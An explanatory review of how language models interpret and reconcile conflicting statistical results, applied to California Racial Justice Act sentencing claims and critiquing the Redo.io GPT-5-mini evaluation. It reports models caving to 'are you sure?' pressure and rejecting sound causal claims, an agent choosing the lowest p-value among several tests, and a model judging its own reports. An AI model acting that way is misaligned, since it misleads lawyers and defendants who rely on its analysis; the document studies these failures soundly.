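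In June 2025, an appeals court rejected a Santa Clara County defendant's claim because the supporting statistical report left out available information without explanation. The court also described what such a report should contain, starting with a clearly defined sample of murder defendants. In October, the California Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to vacate that decision and reconsider it under the newly amended law, and kept the June opinion out of the official reports (*People v. Jimenez*, 2025). A model with access to the June opinion but not the October order could cite guidance that is no longer valid.

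The California Supreme Court first interpreted the Racial Justice Act in June 2026, in four cases. It overturned a death sentence because a prosecutor had compared a Black defendant to a "Bengal tiger", but two justices objected that the rulings otherwise narrowed the law, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026). Because that violation concerned language, the ruling did not help define what counts as a significant statistical difference. AB 1958, a bill to clarify the act's statistical claims, would have stated that defendants do not have to conduct a statistical analysis, but it stalled in the Assembly in May, according to Initiate Justice's *Assembly Bill 1958* (2026).

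### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The Committee on Revision of the Penal Code (2025) asked its staff whether employment discrimination law might help clarify the Racial Justice Act. Employment lawyers have argued about conflicting statistics for decades. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a hiring test or other practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a racial group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This is called disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but workers can still win if there was a less discriminatory alternative.

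Courts and federal agencies measure disparity in two competing ways. The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 guidelines, treats a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Courts more often use significance tests, and since the 1970s many have looked for a gap of at least two or three standard deviations. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to a p-value of 0.05.

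The four-fifths rule measures only the size of a gap, while the result of a significance test also depends on the number of people. The earlier hiring gap of 52% against 49% satisfies the four-fifths rule because women's rate is 94% of men's, but it is highly significant with 10,000 applicants of each sex. A small company that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails the rule, because women's rate is only 60% of men's, but the gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

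In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit had to decide which measure to follow. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs and punished those who failed. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% for White ones. The pass rates were therefore about 98.7% and 99.7%, which put the Black officers' rate at 99% of the White officers', far above the four-fifths threshold. But the difference was so statistically significant that chance was not a realistic explanation.

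The city argued that a one-point gap was too small to matter in practice. The court disagreed and ruled that the officers had shown a disparate impact. It reasoned that Title VII does not separately require practical significance, and that judges would struggle to define it in a principled way. Significance tests already screen out many small differences, which rarely reach significance in samples of ordinary size. Employers can also argue later in the case that a practice is job-related. The court accepted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for agencies and employers, but not as a reason to disregard strong statistical evidence.

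The decision makes sense arithmetically, because the four-fifths ratio depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Black officers were 0.99 times as likely to pass but more than four times as likely to fail, and those who failed could lose their jobs. The lawyer needs a model to report both the pass rates and the failure ratio, because the pass rates alone would make the disparity look trivial and the failure ratio alone would hide how few people failed.

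Other courts have given more weight to the size of the gap. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 78% of Black officers and 90% of White officers passed a written test for promotion to sergeant. The Second Circuit found the gap insufficient even though it was statistically significant, partly because it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. Because the same pair of results can support a claim in Boston but not in New York, a model needs the case's location to explain what the disagreement means.

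The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organizations that receive federal money. These changes did not repeal the disparate-impact provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue, and judges still have to choose between the two measures.

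### Getting a model's analysis admitted

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Judges can use the last two requirements to examine conflicting results, for example by asking why an expert ran three tests and reported one. An expert who adopts a language model's explanation of the conflict must be able to defend it under questioning.

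A federal rules committee has proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. Neither rule governs a lawyer's brief, which is argument and not evidence, so only the lawyer, the opponent or the judge can catch a model's error there.

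California's Racial Justice Act, by contrast, expressly makes statistical evidence admissible at a hearing on a claim, so the dispute there is more likely to be about how much weight the evidence deserves.

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in a New York trust and estates court, shows how a judge can test a chatbot's work. An expert had calculated the losses from a trustee's decision to keep a property in the Bahamas and used Microsoft Copilot to check the figures, but could not remember the prompt or explain how Copilot reached its answer. So the court asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

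Those answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly change an award of damages. The court was concerned that they differed at all and that nobody could explain them. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a hearing should decide whether the method is generally accepted, the test New York uses instead of Rule 702.

At least two of the three answers in *Weber* were wrong, because an investment in a given fund over given dates has only one correct value. Two different p-values, by contrast, may both be defensible, for example if one comes from a test with a continuity correction and the other from a test without it. A lawyer who gets two p-values from a model has to find out whether they differ for a reason like this or because the model miscalculated. Variation as small as Copilot's could also matter more for a p-value, if it moved a result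 across the 0.05 threshold.

### Overstating and understating a disparity

A model can overstate a disparity by reading an odds ratio as a relative risk, counting three calculations on one table as independent confirmation, or converting a p-value into a probability of discrimination. It can understate a disparity by treating a non-significant result as proof of equal treatment, reporting only the outcome that makes the ratio look small, or adjusting for a criminal record without mentioning that biased policing may have affected it.

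Chien and colleagues argue that the Racial Justice Act is meant more to avoid missing real discrimination than to avoid finding it where there is none, which makes the conventional 0.05 threshold a poor fit. They conclude that this threshold is much stricter than the standard of proof at a hearing, "more likely than not". The first point is persuasive, but the comparison is risky because a p-value of 0.40 does not make discrimination 60% likely. Judges therefore can't turn the legal standard into a looser threshold for p-values.

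A gap as large as the one in the *Windom* data would reach the 0.05 threshold only with about 480 defendants. The county had 89 in seven years, so at that rate it would take nearly 38 years to reach 480. If courts required significance, many defendants in small counties could never prove a moderate disparity. But if courts treated every gap at least this large as proof, they would often find violations where there were none. If all 58 California counties charged Black and other defendants alike, and each had a dataset of this size, about 12 would still show such a gap against Black defendants by chance.

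In a first filing, understating the evidence usually does more harm than overstating it, and the defendant bears that harm. If a model tells a prisoner or an overworked public defender that the numbers show nothing, they may never file, in which case nobody else will look at the data and the error will probably never come to light. This matters for Komarla's platform, which drafts evidence for requests for records and hearings. If a filing overstates the evidence, the other side can respond, and the records that the court orders released may correct it. Overstatement at first makes extra work for prosecutors, who have to collect those records, and for courts. But it can also hurt defendants, since judges may reject allegations that are unsupported or that the court's own records contradict.

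At a final hearing, overstating or understating the disparity can do harm. If the judge accepts an overstated disparity, the court may have to vacate a valid sentence and impose a new one, which cannot be longer. If the prosecution's expert exposes the overstatement, the judge may stop trusting the rest of the analysis, and the defendant may lose a claim that could have succeeded with an accurate account. If the defense understates the disparity, the defendant may keep serving an unlawful sentence. The defense lawyer needs the rates, their uncertainty and every defensible adjustment, including those that weaken the client's case, because the prosecution can run them too.

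## How models read a single statistical result

A language model that misreads one result will also misjudge how several results fit together. An easy way to misread a p-value is to treat 0.05 as the dividing line between an effect and no effect. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 then look like opposite findings, although the evidence is nearly the same. Suppose they come from two analyses of one drug trial, and the reader's prior treats all differences between the drugs, including zero, as equally plausible. The probability that the drug with the better results really is better is then one minus half the p-value, or 98% in the first case and 97% in the second.

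Results can be compatible even when their p-values are much further apart. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), the marketing professor Blakeley McShane gives the example of a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a replication with 0.19. If the studies are the same size and point in the same direction, a test of whether their estimates differ gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the results show little sign of conflict. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a paper on unreplicable research, argues that a replication has not failed just because its result is nonsignificant. If two studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, one will be significant and the other nonsignificant 32% of the time.

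### Answers on either side of 0.05

McShane studied this habit in people before testing it in models. In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), McShane and David Gal gave researchers short summaries of made-up experiments and varied the p-value. Researchers in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05. Statisticians showed the same pattern, though somewhat less strongly.

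McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, put the same three questions to language models:

- **Description:** Terminal cancer patients who wrote daily about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5 months. Which statement best summarizes the results?
- **Prediction:** In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. Is another patient from the same population more likely to recover on Drug A?
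- **Decision:** Given the same trial, which drug should doctors prescribe?

The study counts the answer that favors the first group or Drug A as correct at every p-value. For the description, this is correct because 8.2 is more than 7.5. For the prediction, a cautious statistician might choose "cannot be determined", which is also an option, but would then have to choose it at both 0.049 and 0.051. With these recovery rates, the two p-values correspond to trials with about 302 and 297 patients per drug, and that difference is too small to justify changing the answer.

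The researchers asked each question 100 times at each p-value. They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August and September 2024, and later added OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in steps before it answers. At a p-value of 0.049, all six models in the table below gave the correct answer 100 times out of 100 to every question. At 0.051, the number of correct answers was:

| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
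|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 31 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 0 | 18 |

Some models had a second threshold at a p-value of 0.10. GPT-4o recommended Drug A 92 times at 0.099 but only 36 times at 0.101.

Claude 3 Haiku's perfect scores are surprising because it was the smallest and oldest Claude model in the study. But a model that ignored p-values would also score perfectly, so a high score here does not prove understanding.

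The wording of the description question made a large difference. The table shows the results for a version with plain answer options. When each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0 correct answers to 100 at a p-value of 0.051. It had probably taken the plain version as a question about patients in general. The same phrase made little difference to human researchers. Even with the phrase, Claude 3 Opus dropped from 100 correct answers to 41 as the p-value crossed 0.05.

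Warning models about p-value thresholds seldom improved their answers and sometimes made them worse. McShane and colleagues added to the prompt either the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values or only the one that warns against basing conclusions on a threshold. With all six principles, correct predictions at a p-value of 0.051 fell from 31 to 3 for GPT-4o and from 100 to 0 for Claude 3 Haiku. With the single warning, Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose Drug A in the prediction question, even at a p-value of 0.01. The researchers suggest that mentioning thresholds may lead models to give them more weight. o3-mini was a partial exception, as the single warning raised its correct predictions at 0.051 from 0 to 37.

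In the main trials the models could answer only with a letter, so they could not say that the evidence was borderline. They might do better in a written report, although their explanations, when the researchers asked for them, also tended to emphasize thresholds. GPT-4o described a p-value of 0.049 as evidence against the drugs being equal and one of 0.051 as not enough evidence. In a few trials without a p-value, it objected that the summary did not mention whether the difference was significant.

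This means that a model can itself create the conflict between two results. In the earlier table with 60 and 40 cases per 1,000 people, a continuity correction alone moved the p-value from 0.040 to 0.051. A model that answers as GPT-4 Turbo did would predict a difference when given the first p-value but not when given the second, even though both come from the same four counts.

### Choosing and checking a method

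A model also needs to assess whether a method suits the data, because a test deserves less weight when the data do not meet its conditions. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this skill in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* with a benchmark called StatQA. The models received a question and a description of a table's columns, and had to list the relevant columns and every method the data allowed. An answer counted as correct only if both lists were exactly right.

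GPT-4o scored 44% without help. Its score rose to 64.83%, the best for any model without extra training, when the prompt included a worked example and notes on when each method applies. On contingency tables, the kind of data in the lawyer's sentencing records, the same help raised its score from 20% to 65%. A small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, reached 77% after training on similar questions. Three postgraduate statistics students scored 53% with reference notes. The students mostly confused one type of statistical task with another, while the models usually recognized the task but misjudged whether a test applied. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

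Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had statistics PhD students grade models' full solutions to 50 questions on topics such as probability, regression and hypothesis testing. The three models were small and open: LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral-Nemo 7B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 to 5, the DeepSeek model averaged 4.4. Extra training on statistics questions raised Mistral's average from 3.2 to 4.3 and LLaMA's from 3.1 to 3.6.

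The graders separately marked correctness, explanation of the steps, and interpretation and reasoning. Every model scored lowest on correctness, before and after the extra training. LLaMA without the extra training had the widest gap, scoring 2.5 for correctness and 3.6 for explanation. A reader who judges a statistical answer by the quality of its explanation will therefore tend to trust it too much.

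Language models also made this mistake as graders. In one question, a gambler starts with $50 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and the chance of reaching $200 before going broke is 25%. The DeepSeek model gave 3.5 out of 5 to a solution that used the wrong method and arrived at about 5%. It called the solution "mostly correct" even though the correct solution was in its prompt.

### Judging causal claims

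Conflicts are hardest to reconcile when adjusting for another variable changes the answer, as in Simpson's paradox. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls around 15 such problems. They simulated each dataset, so they knew the true causes. In one example, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. To get full marks, a model has to identify age as a confounder, report the drug's effect within each age group, and state that the overall comparison is misleading.

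Du and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model. Each model answered once from the raw data and once by writing code and interpreting the output. o4-mini scored highest both times, with 41% from the raw data and 43% with code. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its scores differed from those given by three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

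Each problem came in five wordings. In the easiest wording of the Simpson's paradox problem, the model is told what the confounder is, told to adjust for it, and asked whether the paradox is present. In the hardest, it is asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all 15 problems, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest wording to 18% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%. Lawyers and doctors who ask a model for help often won't know which variable to adjust for, so the hardest wording is probably closest to real use.

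The same researchers found that models could answer from a name instead of the data. They gave three models datasets about a drink that either improved or damaged health, and labeled each version either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing. A model given sentencing records might similarly report a disparity based on the names of the groups rather than the records.

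Models can also see Simpson's paradox in data that don't support it. Du and colleagues asked models about the success rates of men and women applying for research funding in the Netherlands. The tested models attributed the overall gap to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox. By the researchers' own analysis, the data supported neither explanation, because the differences within disciplines could be due to chance and women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines.

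Models can also be too suspicious of sound claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 454 short cases. One part contained 50 sound causal claims and 50 unsound ones. All five models rejected at least 96% of the unsound claims, but Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the sound ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that objects to nearly every causal claim can look careful, but it doesn't help the user tell a good analysis from a bad one.

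Chang also tested whether the models stuck to their answers under pressure. When the user argued for a flawed conclusion, most models hardly changed their judgments. Telling the model that it was probably wrong and should think again did far more harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 13% of its correct answers and corrected 65% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still slipped from 88% to 85% because it had many more correct answers than wrong ones. GPT-3.5, however, improved from 62% to 87%. Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check its account of conflicting results, especially if that account was probably right already.

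The study's results on counterfactual claims, about what would have happened under other conditions, are harder to use because two sets of figures do not obviously agree. Chang reports that in 92% of cases GPT-5.2 answered that the claim depended on missing information, and presents this as a sign that newer models can become paralyzed by uncertainty. But the paper's error breakdown lists excessive hedging in only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers and counts 59.5% as correct.

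### Errors that running code does not remove

A model makes a calculation error if it works out the wrong chi-square from the lawyer's counts, and an interpretation error if it has the correct p-value of 0.0005 but writes that bias is 99.95% certain. Running code largely removes calculation errors, because statistical software applies the formula exactly, but it doesn't prevent interpretation errors. The questions about cancer patients and drugs required no calculation, so every mistake on them was an interpretation error.

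The CausalPitfalls results fit this distinction, although the comparison isn't clean, since code also spares the model from reading hundreds of rows of raw data. On problems about confounding and selection bias, code raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 47% and o4-mini's from 41% to 62%. Code helped much less on questions about what would have happened otherwise, where GPT-4.1's score rose only from 7% to 12% and o4-mini's fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. Mistral 7B's overall score fell from 14% to 8% with code because its programs often failed to run, but it returned to about 14% when the model had one chance to fix the errors.

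In the more recent *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, write and run its own analyses of 11 datasets and rate its answer to a yes-or-no question from 0 to 100. They then shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between the variables. The agent sometimes still reported a strong relationship.

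A few false alarms are unavoidable, because about one in 20 tests on shuffled data will be significant by chance. The researchers also found two other causes in the agent's work. In some runs the agent misunderstood statistical significance, such as by reading too much into an estimate that was not significant. In others it tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. In both cases, software computed the p-values and the agent made its mistake afterward. The study does not report how often each cause occurred, and it cannot show whether models released later in 2026 still make these errors.

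Rewolinski and colleagues also used a different agent system to look for the stage at which an analysis becomes unstable. They made changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or adding the user's opinion to the question, and had an LLM judge compare the results at each step. The agent's choice of main variables changed least. Its choices of control variables and statistical model changed more, and its conclusion changed most.

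## A direct test: AI reports on racial disparities in California sentencing

Komarla's study of Redo.io directly tests how well a model can combine finished results from several statistical methods, all run on the same data, into one account. It is a small study of one model, GPT-5-mini, by the founder of the platform that uses it. Komarla concludes that the model's ability to reconcile divergent findings is "both limited and inconsistent". The scores provide no evidence about whether it is inconsistent, and they are weaker evidence that it is limited than they appear to be. But the sample report contains a worse mistake than any the scoring could have caught.

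### From prison records to a report

Redo.io's database covers about 95,000 people in California prisons. The state's corrections department released the records under public records law, in versions from December 2023 and spring 2025. One table gives each person's ethnicity, county, sentence type and sentence length, another lists current convictions, and a third lists earlier prison terms. The database omits juvenile cases, misdemeanors, charges that did not end in conviction, and anything else that did not lead to a prison sentence.

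The lawyer first chooses whom to compare. In Komarla's example, a lawyer suspects that Contra Costa County gave Black defendants longer sentences for using guns in robberies, and so filters the records for the county's robbery convictions with a firearm enhancement, which adds time to a sentence. The platform can also find similar cases by representing each one as a list of numbers for features such as the severity of the offense, then measuring how close the lists are. The Racial Justice Act doesn't specify which factors to control for, so the lawyer decides whether to leave out, say, people with earlier violent felonies, and can rerun the analysis if a judge or prosecutor objects.

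Ordinary code then fills in the contingency table and calculates the odds ratio, the relative risk, their confidence intervals and the chi-square test. Komarla didn't have the model do these calculations because general-purpose models had scored 58% on QRData, a 2024 benchmark of statistical and causal questions, and often miscalculated p-values. GPT-5-mini receives the results, the four counts, the names of the groups and the outcome, and excerpts from research on the act. It writes the report in a single response, under fixed headings. Komarla estimates that the process takes an hour and is free to the user, compared with weeks or months and thousands of dollars when a lawyer has to request data and hire an analyst.

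Redo.io published its prompts and grading criteria in a code repository, *ai_evals*. In the prompt, it tells the model to "harmonize" the three results into "a singular narrative", and to open by concluding that there is bias, that there is no bias, or that it is hard to say. It does tell the model to explain clearly if the methods disagree in direction, size or significance, though. The prompt's worked example contains impossible numbers. It pairs an odds ratio of 1.553 with a relative risk of 1.8, which has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 1.7. The estimate lies outside its own interval, and a relative risk can't be further from 1 than the odds ratio for the same table. The example then describes the relative risk as corroborating the odds ratio, although both come from the same four counts.

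### How the reports scored

Komarla generated 30 reports by varying the county, the sentencing outcome, the ethnic groups and the controls for prior record. A rubric with six dimensions set out what a good report should do. Two of the dimensions apply to more than one method, so each report received nine scores between 0 and 1. Human graders scored the reports, and GPT-5-mini, acting as an LLM judge, scored each one 15 times. The averages were:

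| What the report should do | LLM judge | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the odds ratio's confidence interval | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Explain the relative risk's confidence interval | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Relate the odds ratio to the sample size | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Relate the relative risk to the sample size | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Relate chi-square to the sample size | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Compare the methods and reconcile them | 0.69 | 0.78 |
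| Explain the p-value | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Explain the limitations of the data | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Attribute disparities to systemic factors, not criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The overall score counts sample size three times. If each of the six dimensions counted once, the judge's average would be 0.77 and the humans' 0.83.

Sample size was the weakest dimension. Komarla found that the model often reported the group counts without explaining how small samples affect the reliability of the estimates. This is a real failing, but the criteria also call for the report to note that an analysis needs at least 15 cases, and the report-writing prompt doesn't give that figure. The paper says this dimension also covers the balance between the two groups, usually requiring at least a 60–40 split, but the instructions to the judge don't mention balance.

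The prompt tells the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors, so its perfect scores for attribution show only that it followed an instruction.

### The sample report

In the report behind the lawyer's three figures, GPT-5-mini read both ratios in the right direction and noted that the three methods agree. It also correctly explained that the odds ratio shows the larger contrast because the outcome is fairly common, although Komarla writes that current models appear to handle this point unreliably.

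The paper's key to the ratios puts non-White people in the first group, so a value below 1 means that White people are overrepresented. But the sample report puts White people first, so anyone who applied the key to its figures would name the wrong group as overrepresented.

The report leaves out the two rates, which are what most readers would want. The earlier formula gives the rate for Hispanic prisoners:

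p₀ = (0.521 − 0.69) / [0.69 × (0.521 − 1)] = 0.51

Multiplying this by the relative risk of 0.69 gives a rate of 35% for White prisoners. Rounding makes these figures slightly uncertain. The confidence interval for the relative risk is centered closer to 0.70, which would make the rates 53% and 37%. GPT-5-mini had the exact counts, so it could have given the exact rates.

One sentence is enough to reconcile the three results:

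> About 35% of the White prisoners and 51% of the Hispanic prisoners in this comparison have an ordinary fixed-term sentence, so White prisoners are about 0.69 times as likely to have one. The odds ratio for the same gap is 0.521. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0005).

The sample report calls the outcome "DSL" throughout and never explains that this means an ordinary fixed-term sentence. According to *offenses_data*, Redo.io's guide to its records, DSL stands for "Determinate Sentence Length". The other sentence types in the data are second strike, third strike, life with parole, life without parole, and condemned (sentenced to death). California Policy Lab's *Sentence Enhancements in California* explains that a second strike doubles the sentence for a new felony, and a third carries at least 25 years to life if the new felony is serious or violent. DSL is therefore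 the mildest category.

GPT-5-mini nevertheless concluded that the disparity "disfavors Hispanic individuals". By its own figures, about 65% of the White prisoners and 49% of the Hispanic prisoners had one of the heavier sentence types, so White prisoners were about 1.3 times as likely to have one. If a lawyer filed this report for a Hispanic client, the prosecution could use those figures against the client.

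The figures don't show that courts treated White defendants more harshly, either. A fixed term for a serious crime can be longer than a doubled term for a lesser one. The records also cover only people in prison on one date, so many of those with short fixed terms had already left. But the report's conclusion is justified only if there is reason to think a DSL sentence is the worse outcome, and the data guide suggests the opposite.

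The prompt probably contributed to the mistake, because it gives the label without defining it and includes a question about which group the bias points toward. No dimension of the rubric covers whether the outcome is good or bad for the defendant, so a report could get this backward and still receive full marks. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), which describes a second evaluation of the platform in October, reprints the same report as its example, with the conclusion unchanged.

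### Whose inconsistency?

The judge's 15 scores for the same report varied most on cross-method comparison, with an average standard deviation of 0.11. This variation comes from the judge, since GPT-5-mini wrote each report only once, so it is not evidence for Komarla's interpretation that the model reconciles findings inconsistently. Testing the model's consistency would require generating many reports from the same results and comparing them.

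A spread of 0.11 is not large on this scale, either, since the five levels in the criteria are a quarter of a point apart. The judge may simply have given 0.75 ("good") three times out of four and 0.5 ("moderate") the rest of the time, which would produce the published mean of 0.69 and standard deviation of 0.11. The reports differed little on this dimension, with averages between 0.58 and 0.75.

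Whether the model's ability is "limited" depends on why the reports lost points. For full marks, a report has to compare the values of the odds ratio and the relative risk, mention how far apart they are, explain the difference between odds and probability, discuss what any gap implies, and relate the chi-square result to both ratios. Redo.io gave the judge the precalculated difference between the ratios and a label describing them as similar, moderately different or conflicting, but the writer's prompt contains neither.

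That prompt also has contradictory instructions about numbers. One is "Do not repeat numerical outputs in the report", but a later one requires the model to specify the numerical outputs of each method. A model that follows the first instruction loses points for it. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave 0.5 to a report in which the model defined both ratios, noted that they pointed in the same direction, and connected the chi-square result to the confidence intervals. The judge faulted the report for not stating and comparing the two values. This is a fair complaint about a report for a court, but it is poor evidence that the model couldn't reconcile the methods.

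A human grader, whose comment appears next to the judge's, also gave a score of 0.5. The grader wrote that the results were statistically significant and that the report failed to mention the conceptual differences between the methods. The judge had described the results as non-significant and the conceptual definitions as clear. If both were grading the same report, as the layout suggests, at least one of them misread it, and a reader who saw only the scores would miss the disagreement.

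### Few conflicts to reconcile

The reports may have given the model little practice with real disagreement. In the sample report all three results are significant. The paper gives detailed results for two other comparisons, and the methods agree there too:

| Comparison with White prisoners | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black prisoners, drug crimes | 0.48 (0.09 to 2.38) | 0.32 | 0.57 |
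| Mexican prisoners, property crimes | 1.89 (0.78 to 4.55) | 1.52 | 0.22 |

Neither result is significant by either method. Komarla does not say how many of the 30 reports involved methods that disagreed, and lists contradictory results among the cases to test in future work.

Such cases would be rare in an ordinary sample of counties and outcomes. Six of the paper's eight patterns involve some disagreement, and all six require a borderline result or small counts. In four of them, one ratio's confidence interval would have to barely include 1 and the other's barely exclude it. The rubric instead uses "conflicting" to mean a large gap between the odds ratio and the relative risk. That gap is a harmless difference of scale, and the model needs only one fact to explain it.

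The platform does seem to have a built-in source of borderline conflicts. Its published figures suggest that the code applies Yates's continuity correction, which the paper's formula omits. For the property-crime comparison, the confidence interval implies that the odds ratio is about 1.4 standard errors from 1, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 2.0, but the platform reports 1.52. The reported chi-square is also too low in the other two sets of results.

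This could matter for a table like the earlier one, with 60 and 40 cases per 1,000 people. Both ratios would have confidence intervals that exclude 1, but the corrected chi-square test would give a p-value of 0.051. GPT-5-mini would then have to explain the disagreement from a prompt that doesn't mention the correction that caused it. The model could guess the cause correctly or invent a deeper reason, and a study of how models reconcile conflicting results would need many tables like this one to check which they do.

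### The author's replies, and the graders

GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the reports, and language models tend to favor their own output. Komarla acknowledges the problem but sees no clear pattern of leniency, because the model gave lower scores than the humans on seven of the nine measures. Its scores were higher only on p-values and equal on attribution.

This makes it less likely that self-preference inflated the totals. It doesn't rule out the bias, since a judge can grade everything more strictly than human graders do and still be more lenient with its own writing than with another model's. Komarla planned to test other models for this reason.

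The comparison also depends on the quality of the human graders. The paper's abstract calls them statisticians, but the study required only upper-division undergraduate training in statistics. The paper does not report how many people graded or how often they agreed. Either score could be right on the limitations of the data, where humans gave 0.94 and the judge gave 0.75.

Some of the published scores are inconsistent. The table of selected results gives the drug-crime report 1.0 for cross-method comparison, but the summary of all 30 reports gives a maximum of 0.75. The property-crime report has an overall score of 0.89, above the summary's maximum of 0.84. Both reports score 1.0 on limitations, where the maximum is again 0.75. The selected scores might come from single gradings and the maximums from averages over 15 gradings, but the judge almost always gave 0.75 on limitations, so two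 perfect scores would be odd. The selected scores might also come from an earlier version of the evaluation. The mismatch doesn't affect the main averages much, but the two selected reports are not safe to quote as typical.

Komarla's advice is more cautious than the phrase "court-ready" in the paper's title. Komarla recommends using the reports only in the early stages of a case, and only after a lawyer has reviewed them, paying particular attention to sample size and the comparison of methods. Komarla also warns that fluent, confident prose makes a model's errors harder to notice. The DSL report is an example, but its error was about what the outcome meant, which a lawyer following this advice might not have checked.

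### The October 2026 retest

GPT-5-mini was a small, inexpensive model, and far stronger ones now exist. Komarla and Szymanski tried 11 combinations of model and reasoning level from OpenAI and Anthropic, and chose Anthropic's Opus at a high reasoning setting. The paper refers to the models as Opus, Sonnet and GPT, without version numbers. Each report took Opus about 55 seconds and cost eight cents. The researchers also revised the prompt and gave the model more background on comparing statistical methods. An OpenAI model judged each of 30 new reports 15 times, and three domain experts also graded them.

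| | Judge, first study | Judge, retest | Humans, first study | Humans, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-method comparison | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Sample size (average of three scores) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Limitations of the data | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

About four-fifths of the judge's overall improvement came from the three sample size scores. Cross-method comparison barely changed, even though the researchers gave it five times the weight of any other dimension when choosing the model. They explain the extra weight by saying that cross-method comparison was the weakest dimension in the first study, but all three sample size scores were lower.

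The judge's scores for reconciling methods seem to reflect a ceiling in the grading more than a skill that better models still lack. The researchers kept all nine dimensions of the rubric unchanged, and the cross-method scores barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around 0.74. The judge seems to have given nearly every report 0.75, the mark for a good comparison with minor aspects missing. One of those aspects may be the size of the gap between the two ratios, since the new prompt forbids the model to perform any computation. The judge's score for limitations looks like a ceiling too, since it stayed at 0.75 in both studies, whichever model wrote the reports, while the humans gave almost full marks.

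The experts disagreed too widely to settle the matter. Their standard deviation on cross-method comparison was 0.35, about what three graders would produce by scoring one report 0.35, 0.9 and 1. Across the whole rubric, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha can be low when nearly all scores are high, because there is little variation for graders to agree about, but that can't explain a standard deviation as large as 0.35. The researchers blamed an ambiguous rubric, decided the experts needed practice applying it consistently, and did not approve the system for release.

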